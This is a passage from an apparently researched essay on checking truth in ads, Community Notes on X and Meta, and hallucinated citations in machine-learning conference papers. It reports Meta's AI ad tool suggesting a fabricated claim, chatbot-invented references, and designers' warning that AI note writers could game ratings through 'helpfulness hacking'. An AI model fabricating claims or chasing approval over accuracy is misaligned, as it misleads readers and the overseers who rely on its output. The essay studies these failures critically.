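The platform does ask some advertisers for other documents. Companies that sell cryptocurrency trading or online gambling need written permission, and those advertising financial products may have to prove their identity and show that a regulator has authorised them. These are sensible precautions against fraud, since fraudsters prefer not to give their real names, but they don't stop a licensed bank from advertising the wrong interest rate.

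According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company also measures accuracy by comparing its AI systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and testing whether the systems correctly identify violations. A system could score perfectly on these tests and still approve every false claim that breaks no rule.

### How certain Meta had to be

On 6 November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a cache of internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the story, which is part of a series that won the two reporters a prize. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud.

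Meta's automated systems had flagged many of the advertisers responsible. But Meta banned an advertiser only if the systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Suspected fraudsters below that level paid higher prices in Meta's ad auctions.

If the systems accurately give 100 advertisers an 80% probability of fraud, 80 of them are frauds, but all 100 can keep advertising because the threshold for a ban is 95%. At 95%, there are 19 frauds for every honest advertiser, so a threshold that high makes sense only if banning one honest business is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue. On British television, the burden of proof is on the advertiser, who can't broadcast a claim with weak evidence even if nobody suspects fraud.

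This comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because a ban shuts out a whole business, while Clearcast only rejects a script, which the agency can rewrite. Meta also argued that higher prices would make suspicious advertisers lose more auctions. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that testing showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which may well be true. But people who saw a flagged ad had no way of knowing that Meta had charged the advertiser extra for it.

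The documents also describe a list of 146 scams that Singapore police had sent to Meta. Staff found that only 23% of them broke the company's policies. The other 112 or so violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", and the ones Meta left alone included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. Even a reviewer who applied the rules perfectly would have passed these.

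Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's approach. He called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it. The estimate also covered illegal gambling and banned products, so even an accurate version wouldn't measure false advertising. Stone said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The drop is encouraging, although people may also stop reporting when nothing happens. According to a 2023 document, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who were messaging users.

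Horwitz then tested the system with his own ads, which asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, a return that compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He bought the ads through agencies that resold accounts from Meta's Chinese partners. Meta doesn't immediately take down ads from such accounts when its software flags them. His ads began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users.

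Before that, Meta's own AI tool had offered to improve the wording. One of its suggestions was to promise "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz had no such system and rejected the suggestion because Reuters doesn't allow its reporters to make false statements. As with Deloitte's citations, a step meant to make the work more effective would have added a fabrication.

### Scam ads in 2026

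In March, Meta (2026) announced that it had removed 159 million scam ads the year before, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Neither number shows what share of scam ads Meta catches. The 92% leaves out every scam ad that Meta never found. The 159 million can't be compared with the 15 billion a day in the documents, because that figure counts each time an ad is shown, and Meta can show one ad to thousands of people.

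By the end of 2026, Meta also wants 90% of its ad revenue to come from advertisers whose identity it has verified, up from 70%. When The Record asked why the goal wasn't 100%, Meta replied that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". Cost may be another reason. Reuters reported that, in internal documents, Meta had put the cost of verifying everyone at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. Verification does seem to reduce scam ads somewhat. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, scam ads immediately fell by up to 29%, though many of the blocked ads then ran in other countries.

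Rhode Island sued Meta on 22 October, the first US state to do so over these ads, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. The case may be difficult to win. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in an earlier suit that its terms don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content. In another case, about two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated, a federal judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

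Meta could hardly copy Clearcast's method for every ad. The ASA says Clearcast clears tens of thousands of ads a year, and Meta's removals alone were more than a thousand times that. But Meta already requires advance permission for gambling and cryptocurrency ads, so it could also ask for evidence in a few categories where false claims do the most damage, such as investment returns and cures.

### The American rule

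In the United States, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it, but nobody has to look at the evidence before the ad runs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out the requirement in a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision. If an ad says something like "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC expects the firm to have at least that level of proof. If the ad mentions no particular support, the FTC assumes that consumers still expect a reasonable basis. The FTC's training slides make clear that the rule also covers claims an ad only implies.

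An advertiser who invents a figure has therefore broken the rule even if the figure later turns out to be right. A firm can also follow the rule and still make a false claim, if it had good evidence for the claim at the time.

The advertiser keeps the evidence on file, and the FTC may ask for it later. Like the lawyer's signature under Rule 11, this relies on the threat of a penalty to encourage care. The threat probably works quite well on a toothpaste manufacturer with a legal department and a brand to protect, but it will not deter somebody who has rented an account for $30 and plans to abandon it next week.

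Britain has much the same rule for online ads. Under the ASA's code for non-broadcast advertising, marketers must hold documentary evidence before they submit an ad for publication, but they don't have to show it to anyone first. So a British company can need Clearcast's approval to make a claim on television but only its own approval to make the same claim on Instagram. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* reminds advertisers that the code applies however they made the ad.

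Clearcast moved into online advertising in September 2026 with iClear, an AI tool that assesses scripts, pictures and video, and allClear, a review by its staff. iClear usually responds within minutes, but Clearcast's *iClear and allClear FAQs* describe it as risk screening, not clearance. Clearcast doesn't list evidence among what users upload to iClear. The tool can presumably warn an advertiser that a claim needs proof, but without the proof it can't judge whether the claim is true.

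### Half the world's cheese

Early in 2025 Google released 50 videos, one for each state, about small businesses using its Workspace software with Gemini, its AI model. Fortune (2025) reports that in the Wisconsin video, the owner of Wisconsin Cheese Mart calls himself "the worst writer ever" and asks Gemini to describe Gouda. According to the description on screen, Gouda accounted for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption". Google planned to show the ad during the Super Bowl on 9 February.

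A user of the social network X noticed the error first. Entrepreneur's *Google Re-Edited Its AI-Generated Super Bowl Ad* quotes the user's post, which called the ad "AI slop" and added, "Cheddar & mozzarella would like a word." The second remark is a decent truth check, because if Gouda made up half of all the cheese people eat, cheddar, mozzarella and every other cheese would together have to make up the other half. The economist Andrew Novakovic told The Verge, in *Google's AI Super Bowl ad is wrong about cheese*, that Gouda was probably the most common variety in world trade but "almost assuredly not the most widely consumed".

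Google denied that Gemini had hallucinated the figure and blamed inaccurate websites, according to TechRadar's *Google fumbles Gemini Super Bowl ad's cheese statistic*. The shop's owner, McNulty, also told WPR that the figure came from another website, and he asked Google to change the ad. Google had cut the claim from the video by 5 February, according to Android Authority's *Sounded Gouda, but wasn't* (2025).

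Google's defence may be correct, and it matters to anyone trying to improve Gemini, because a model that invents figures needs a different repair from one that repeats figures from unreliable websites. It makes no difference to a viewer who repeats the figure. A source shows where a claim came from, but checking whether the claim is true also means asking how its writer could know. Here, the writer would need figures on how much of each variety people eat in every large country, and someone writing a web page about cheese is unlikely to have collected them. Finding the same percentage on several sites adds little evidence if they copied it from one another.

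A quick search would have shown that the Sun-Times's books were invented, but a search for the Gouda figure would have seemed to confirm it. Checking that a source exists doesn't catch errors that a chatbot has picked up from somebody else.

If Google had wanted to show the ad on British television, the script would have included the description, because Clearcast requires all on-screen text. A reviewer would probably have asked for evidence, since viewers take percentages as objective claims, but might have let this one pass because Google was selling software, not cheese. Clearcast doesn't accept web links or press releases as evidence, but it does accept screenshots of websites inside a signed document, so Google could have sent screenshots of the pages that misled Gemini. The outcome would then have depended on whether the reviewer asked where the number on those pages came from.

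Clearance would probably still have stopped the claim, partly because someone at Google would have had to put a senior colleague's name to it. Meta's review would almost certainly have passed it. The ad contained no nudity, weapons or get-rich-quick scheme, Google would not look like a suspicious advertiser, and fact-checkers had probably not examined the claim about Gouda. Under the American rule, a few unsourced web pages look like weak evidence for a claim about the whole world, but the FTC has little reason to pursue a software ad over a statistic about cheese.

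Google avoided broadcasting the false figure about cheese because it released the video days before the game, which gave the public time to review it. Most people have eaten cheddar and mozzarella, so they had some basis for doubting the figure. A false figure about a less familiar subject, such as industrial solvents, might have aired as planned.

### What substantiation misses

Clearcast's *NOG 1. Compliance* says the broadcasting rules require broadcasters or their clearance body to "independently assess evidence". A consultant can form an independent opinion, but the advertiser chooses which evidence to send. If a useless toothpaste has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one trial, a company that runs five trials has a 23% chance of at least one good result, and it can submit only that one. Clearcast asks for comprehensive evidence, and a consultant may recognise a weak study, but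 nobody can assess a trial that the company never mentions. A public register of trials would therefore help more than stricter scrutiny of the trials that companies submit.

Vague praise needs no evidence. The British code allows "puffery", meaning obvious exaggeration that viewers are unlikely to take literally, as long as it doesn't materially mislead. This is reasonable, since testing a claim like "the world's happiest breakfast" would be pointless, but it lets advertisers who can't support a precise claim make a vague one instead. The Gouda description also called it "one of the most popular cheeses in the world", which is much harder to disprove than a claim with a number and nearly as persuasive.

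Other claims are literally true but misleading. Clearcast's guidance lets a shop call its prices "unbeatable" if they match the lowest elsewhere. A sale can offer "up to" 50% off if about a tenth of the goods carry the full discount. By Novakovic's account, Google could probably have called Gouda the world's most traded cheese, backed this with real trade figures, and left viewers thinking it was the most eaten.

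The ASA considers the overall impression an ad creates as well as its specific claims, and the FTC requires evidence for what an ad implies. But evidence can't settle what viewers will infer, so someone has to judge that before deciding which evidence to ask for. Horwitz had lawyers approve his ad, and he limited its text to a question about whether people wanted 10% a week. A question can't be false, so a reviewer who only looked for claims to substantiate could have passed it. Considering what a hopeful reader would conclude would have given the reviewer a reason to ask for the accounts.

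## Content moderation: rules about harm, and notes chosen by agreement

Meta starts reviewing an ad before it runs, but an ordinary post on Facebook, Instagram or X usually appears as soon as its author submits it. Most moderation happens afterwards, when staff and software look for posts that break the platform's written rules on subjects such as threats, nudity, hate speech and fraud.

A classifier, a program trained on posts that people have labelled, estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. If the estimate is very high, the platform may remove the post automatically. If the estimate is lower, or if other users report the post, a human reviewer may compare the post with the rule. An author whose post is removed can appeal, and the platform considers whether the first decision applied the rule correctly. A very small number of Meta's cases go to the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent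 body that Meta funds.

### A rumour that breaks no rule

DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, mentions a false viral rumour that James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, was in a mental institution. If somebody repeated it on Facebook in one polite sentence, the classifier would detect no threat, slur or nudity. If a user reported the post, the reviewer would apply the bullying rules, which allow much unpleasant talk about politicians, and would probably leave it up. An appeal would compare the same sentence with the same rules, so the post could pass through every stage without anyone having to check whether the rumour is true.

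Platforms do ban some falsehoods. Meta's rules have long covered posts that give the wrong election date and false medical claims that could lead to imminent physical harm. A reviewer needs to know the facts to apply these rules, but only because the falsehood threatens a harm named in the rules. In January 2025 Meta said it would lift restrictions on some topics and focus its enforcement on "illegal and high-severity violations", according to TipRanks' *Meta ending third-party fact-checking program, moving to Community Notes program*.

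### Fact-checkers who could not check politicians

For years Meta also paid outside organisations, including the news agency AFP, to check facts. Their journalists picked posts that looked false, researched them and rated each one. If they rated a post false, Meta left it up but attached a warning and showed it to fewer people, so this independent truth check did not block posts.

Mantzarlis (2026) points out in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that Meta did not let the fact-checkers flag false posts by politicians. The company argued that voters should see what politicians say and judge it for themselves. The principle is respectable, but it had the odd result that a fact-checker could label an ordinary user's post repeating a senator's false claim but not the senator's own post, which probably had far more readers.

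Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025. When the programme closed that April, Meta said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that it would "no longer show new fact check labels" in the United States and that notes written and rated by users would gradually appear instead.

The programme continues elsewhere for now, and AFP still checks posts for it in 26 languages. But according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries in September 2026 as a step towards replacing fact-checkers, without saying when it would replace them.

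The tests began six months after the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned of risks in repressive countries, some elections, and crises. The Board thought notes could improve debate if they were numerous enough, quick enough, and hard to manipulate. It also doubted that their design made them suitable as a platform's main tool against misinformation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. The Board did not evaluate how well notes work in the United States, so its doubts concern the design more than the results. Meta promised in its *Community Notes PAO* to "fully consider" the Board's criteria for choosing countries.

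### Whether a platform should rule on truth

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the fact-checking programme had led to "too much censorship". Fact-checkers reject this, but there is a good case for keeping a platform's staff out of disputes about truth. DiResta, who has studied election rumours, observes that such rumours spread partly because some turn out to be true. A company that deleted every unproven claim would delete some accurate ones before anyone could confirm them, and governments would press it to delete more.

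The number of posts makes this worse. A truth check with a 5% false-positive rate, as in the earlier worked example, would wrongly flag 50 million of every billion true posts. Enforcing a rule against nudity also produces mistakes, but a reviewer can usually see whether a picture breaks the rule.

These are strong arguments against deleting falsehoods but weaker ones against labelling them. A reader who thinks the fact-checker is wrong can still read a labelled post, although Meta did limit speech by showing labelled posts to fewer people. Meta paid outsiders, rather than its own staff, to decide what was true, and they checked only a few posts. After Meta ended the programme, no professional fact-checker was assigned to Talarico's rumour, and the job fell to whichever users volunteered.

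Meta's volunteers have at least been free to correct politicians. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Meta's platforms in the United States in the month before the 2026 midterms and used an AI model to sort them by topic. About a quarter were about politics, and some of these debunked politicians' claims. But many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Meta told Mantzarlis that it publishes an average of about 240 notes a day.

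### How X picks a note

Meta took its model from Community Notes on X, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X doesn't simply count the votes. It estimates how much of a note's support comes from people who would be expected to like it anyway. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core formula:

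predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a constant that reflects how favourable ratings are in general. The rater's term, iᵤ, is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The note's own term, iₙ, accounts for the remaining approval, and X treats it as the note's helpfulness.

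The program finds the values that best fit all past ratings, which cover about three million notes and 1.5 million raters, and recalculates them every hour. It is given no political labels, but a rater's viewpoint number correlates closely with their politics. X shows a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets further conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones. X also runs newer scoring models that can admit notes the core formula hasn't.

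Suppose eight right-leaning and two left-leaning people rate each of two notes. Let μ be 0.2, let every rater's term be zero, and let viewpoint be +1 for right-leaning raters and −1 for left-leaning raters.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Eight right-leaning raters | 8 helpful | 6 helpful, 1 somewhat, 1 not |
| Two left-leaning raters | 2 not helpful | 1 helpful, 1 somewhat |
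| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Note's own term, iₙ | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.50 | 0.03 |

A simple vote would treat the notes alike. But fitting the partisan note's ratings requires 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, which gives iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.5, so the partisan note fails both tests. The bridging note seems to pass easily, because most of its support doesn't depend on which side the rater is on.

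That calculation leaves out a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero. The penalty on a note's own term is five times the penalty on its viewpoint, so the program prefers to explain approval by viewpoint where it can. According to Laprevotte, the effect on iₙ resembles giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero:

iₙ = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings and r is the average approval left after subtracting the other terms. If the viewpoints stay fixed, the bridging note's 0.58 shrinks to 0.31 with its ten ratings, so X wouldn't show it yet. With 20 ratings of the same quality it would reach 0.401 and just qualify.

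The penalty stops a handful of friends from pushing a note onto a post, but it can also make a "helpful" rating slightly reduce a note's chance of appearing. If the rater is generous and shares the note's viewpoint, the formula may attribute 0.65 of the rating to the constant, the rater and the matching viewpoint. That leaves 0.35 for the note itself, which is less than the required 0.40.

### What agreement says about truth

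Neither the formula nor the thresholds refer to truth, so this is a fitness check. But it is better than a check for house style, because agreement across viewpoints is some evidence that a note is true. A false note that favors the right will annoy raters on the left, which gives them a reason to open its source, just as a lawyer has a reason to check the other side's citations.

*Fact-check?* (2026) roughly measures how displayed notes relate to accuracy, using 19,042 posts that X users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check. Displayed notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. A displayed note therefore multiplies the odds that a post is inaccurate by about 4.4. If half the posts were inaccurate, about 81% of those with a note would be. More than a third of the displayed notes on "accurate" posts raised issues such as framing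 or outdated details without disputing the main claim, so the real gap may be wider. But Grok's verdicts can be wrong, and the notes could contain the same errors.

Evidence about the quality of the notes is mixed. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) describes an AI-assisted evaluation of health notes that people had rated helpful, which judged 11.7% of them irrelevant and 14.0% incorrect. Common faults included claims that the cited source didn't support and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. A claim with a bad source can still be true, so the 14.0% probably overstates how many notes were false, but it does suggest that many raters don't read the source closely.

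Agreement is least useful when both sides share a mistake. If somebody wrote a note saying that Gouda makes up half of the world's cheese consumption, Democrats and Republicans could agree that it was helpful, because their political differences don't affect what they know about cheese. The formula relies on raters who disagree, but their errors are independent only on questions where that disagreement matters.

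Choosing notes by agreement also fails when the truth favors one side. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer posted screenshots of vote totals on the Associated Press website as evidence that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The totals had changed because the agency was updating them. The agency, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. According to DiResta, people and AI programs both submitted notes, but none passed the rating process.

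The Straits Times reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked for posts on X that made false claims about the midterms and found notes on only 13 of them. NewsGuard said 93.1% had no note, which implies a total of roughly 190 posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, had made at least four of the false claims, and none of those had a note.

### Useful notes that appear late or never

X shows only about 9% of the notes that people and programs propose, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. The other 91% includes mistaken, duplicate and unnecessary notes, so the low rate doesn't prove that the system is failing. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that met every core condition except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like those they already had. But among those at least 180 days old, 69% got no further ratings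 from established contributors after the third day.

Laprevotte then tested a rule that would publish a note once it had stronger support, on eight measures, than at least five notes X had already published. For notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X had shown. In ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, 86% were "helpful" for the added notes, compared with 87% for the notes that only X's system had picked. X therefore seems to withhold tens of thousands of useful notes a year, though "useful" here still means that raters liked them.

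*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that new ratings can take away a note's helpful status, and X then removes the note from the post. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that refuted a baseless story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note became visible after about three hours. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it was gone. Columbia Journalism Review found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

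Making notes easier to publish would help against this kind of attack but make it easier for attackers to push notes through. In Laprevotte's simulations of X's current system, one established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted. Adding the new rule cut that to 6% but raised the share of targeted notes that five accounts could push through from 4% to 18%.

Miller and colleagues cite a study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared. But Laprevotte cites research suggesting that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If reposts follow the same pattern, a 46% drop in the remaining fifth reduces the total by only about 9%. Professional fact-checkers are no quicker. In the 2022 midterms, their median response came four days after a false story first appeared.

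Notes on widely known falsehoods often cite professional fact-checkers, so comparing the two as rivals is a little misleading. If Meta stops paying for fact checks in Latin America, its volunteer note writers there may have fewer sources to cite.

### Notes that AI writes and people rate

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues, several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed letting language models write notes alongside people in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Both would submit notes to the same pool, but only people would rate them, because the designers thought that trust in a note depends on who judges it, regardless of who wrote it.

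The designers also warned that a model that learns to earn high ratings could become very good at writing persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that aren't accurate, which they called "helpfulness hacking". Agreement among raters would then be weak evidence that a note is true. The designers suggested that AI assistants could help raters by debating a note, with one attacking its sources and another defending it.

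X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025. A new writer must pass three automatic tests on 50 trial notes. At least 95% of the notes must contain a working link, and at least 98% must avoid abuse. The third test uses a model to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. The link test shows only that a page exists, like the test an Australian official ran on Deloitte's footnotes.

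After that, a writer's daily limit on notes depends on how people rated their earlier ones. A net success rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. X therefore rewards writers for approval and has no separate reward for accuracy.

The busiest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to X's own team. It uses two versions of Grok, one of which the team trained further on notes that people had found helpful. Both search the web and can skip a post if they don't find good enough sources. Other models then discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. In June 2026, the program received 682,889 posts from X's largest feed. It drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes for 8,981. X eventually displayed a note on 946 of those.

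One of these filters does compare a note with evidence, but only when the post contains a picture or video. A model receives screenshots of the post and of the pages the note cites. A note that says an old photograph is being passed off as new fails unless a cited page shows exactly the same photograph. Checks like this could catch many invented sources.

Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer now produces 52% of the notes that X shows, while using only 22% of the ratings. The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI writers were introduced. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% have no note proposed by a person. Users still formally decide which notes appear, as X's principle requires, but X's own software now writes about half of the notes they approve.

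An outside test had similar results on quality. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political views, and smallest among those on the right. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers get access to a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes often arrive later and get fewer ratings.

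Asking people to help the AI has worked less well so far. Since February 2026 X has also had "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that 1.8% of these reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. A shortage of raters seems to be one reason, and many of the posts had attracted no other notes. Revision raised the notes' scores, but suggestions with a link or another checkable claim didn't improve them significantly more than other suggestions did. That result comes from only 285 revisions, but it is what one would expect if raters respond mainly to how a note reads.

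These results measure whether people liked the notes, so they can't settle the designers' worry about persuasive errors. A model that had learned to write convincing falsehoods would also get good ratings. To find out, fact-checkers would need to read the sources for a random sample of the AI notes that X has displayed. X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders could do this without its help. Meta publishes only a dashboard of about 40 notes from the previous day, and Mantzarlis had to collect the rest from a data feed behind the dashboard.

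## Conference papers that passed expert review with references to nothing

Machine-learning conferences choose reviewers for their expertise, whereas people who rate notes on X don't have to know anything about the subject. The conferences usually assign at least three reviewers to each paper. In 2025, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) accepted 5,290 of its 21,575 submissions. Dozens of the accepted papers cited works that don't exist, and two of those works had an author called "Firstname Lastname".

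### What reviewers score

NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) ask reviewers to score each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. Quality means technical soundness, including whether proofs or experiments support the claims. This review is far more demanding than a style edit and can catch real errors, such as a gap in a proof, but nearly everything the reviewer looks at comes from the authors.

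The list of reviewers' tasks doesn't include looking up references. Reviewers consider citations mostly to see whether a paper has left out relevant work. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, gives its reviewers the example of a paper that compares its algorithm with a slow rival and doesn't mention a faster one. A reviewer who knows the field can spot that omission without opening any references. NeurIPS also suggests that reviewers be careful about following links in a paper, because the links may be unsafe or may record the visitor's internet address, which could help authors identify a reviewer who is supposed to be anonymous.

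Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the NeurIPS board says it told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. The public guidelines don't include that instruction, so the board may have sent it separately. A reviewer can flag every suspicious reference they notice without looking any up.

Looking up every reference by hand would be slow. *GhostCite* (2026) analysed 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, or about 39 per paper. At two minutes per reference, checking one paper would take 78 minutes. Spot checks would be quicker and still useful. If one of a paper's 39 references were false and four reviewers each looked up five at random, the chance of finding it would be about 42%. Authors often don't check either. In the *GhostCite* survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they copied ready-made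 reference entries without checking them, and 44.4% said they would take no action on a suspicious reference.

### A hundred false references at NeurIPS

GPTZero, the company that examined KPMG's report, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers. Its software searched the web and academic databases for each reference, and a member of staff checked everything it flagged. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 confirmed cases in 53 papers, although its table contains only 51 titles. Each paper had gone to between three and five reviewers. All but four of the papers had one or two false references, and one, about measuring uncertainty in language models, had 13.

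Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault.

| Fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: nothing matches a real work | 66% | A journal article about avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Partial corruption: real and false details mixed | 27% | A real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
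| Hijacked identifier: a working link to a different paper | 4% | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" |
| Placeholder: an unfinished entry | 2% | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title that doesn't exist | 1% | An article on the inner workings of GPT-2 by "Nanda, N." |

The "few-shot learning" reference lists five authors and an identifier from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before review. The identifier leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who clicked the link and saw a real paper might well have stopped checking. Ansari coded 33 of the 100 references as having this fault, usually alongside another. Testing links, as the Australian official did with Deloitte's footnotes, would not catch these.

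"Total fabrication" is probably too strong a term for some of the 66. Ansari applies it to "Mineclip", a supposed paper by Mehdi Azabou and others. The researchers who cited it later told GPTZero that something had gone wrong in generating the reference, and that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper by Azabou and different co-authors. Only the first author's name and the opening "Mine" had survived, so no reader could have identified the real source. An entry that looks invented may therefore once have been a correct reference.

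Ansari also suggests that chatbots may learn false references from earlier papers. The evidence is a single invented citation in a NeurIPS paper that had also appeared in an earlier preprint. But both titles begin with the name of the same technique, "NFL-BA", so the preprint looks like an earlier draft of the NeurIPS paper, and the authors may have reused their own reference list.

### Why a later count was higher

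*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two references that are likely hallucinations. This is about eight times GPTZero's rate for papers with two or more, which is 0.6% (29 papers in its table). GPTZero's full count of 53 papers, about 1% of those it scanned, includes papers with only one.

Part of the gap comes from what each team chose to publish. Shmatko and colleagues say they found hundreds of hallucinated citations but list only the 100 they had confirmed, so their count is a minimum. Russinovich and colleagues count references that their software flagged as "likely" to be false, and some of those are probably real.

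The definitions explain less of the difference than one might expect. Russinovich and colleagues ignore a wrong year or venue, but both they and GPTZero count a real title with a substantially wrong author list. GPTZero's table includes a well-known paper on speeding up language models, cited with only one author's surname correct. Still, someone has to decide when a sloppy author list counts as false, and a slightly stricter standard could add many papers. The true share of papers with at least two false references is probably between 0.6% and 5%.

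The later team's software, RefChecker, looks for each reference in several scholarly databases. A language model then searches the web for doubtful entries (Russinovich, *RefChecker*). If it finds a more likely source than the database did, the program compares the reference with that source before reporting a result. One scan of a whole conference cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking all 21,575 NeurIPS submissions would have cost less than $900.

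### ACL's final check

In 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) ran an automated check on papers that had already passed expert review, a process it describes in *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). The conference received 12,148 submissions and accepted 4,459, either in the main programme or in a companion volume called Findings. Reviewers had already noticed many nonexistent references during review, and ACL had rejected the papers containing them. So some reviewers do check references, or know the literature well enough to notice a fake title.

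The programme chairs then ran the final versions of the accepted papers through WisPaper, a tool that flags doubtful citations. They and other senior reviewers confirmed each flag by hand. More than 100 accepted papers, a little over 2%, cited literature that didn't exist. That is in line with *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which examined nearly 18,000 papers from ACL and two related conferences. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that the share with a possible hallucination rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

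A detection rate for human reviewers would be useful, but ACL doesn't say how many false references they caught. The reviewers also read the papers before authors revised and reformatted them for publication, and a chatbot could have corrupted some references then, as happened with Deloitte's footnotes. The chairs recommend running the check on both the submission and the final version, which would address this problem.

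ACL rejected all the affected papers. The database check was blocking, because no reviewer's score could make up for failing it, and independent, because the databases didn't come from the authors. The chairs called the false references a clear violation of ethics policy, but acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. According to a later update, ACL's executive decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so presumably the authors can correct their references and try again.

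### The cost of false alarms

The automated check costs four cents, but people still have to review what it flags. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submitted papers and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. At five minutes each, checking them would take 750 hours. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation. The programme chairs told Naddaf and Quill that they had rejected every paper found to contain a hallucinated reference, but declined to say how many that was. ICLR doesn't act on a detection tool's flag until a senior reviewer has found concrete evidence.

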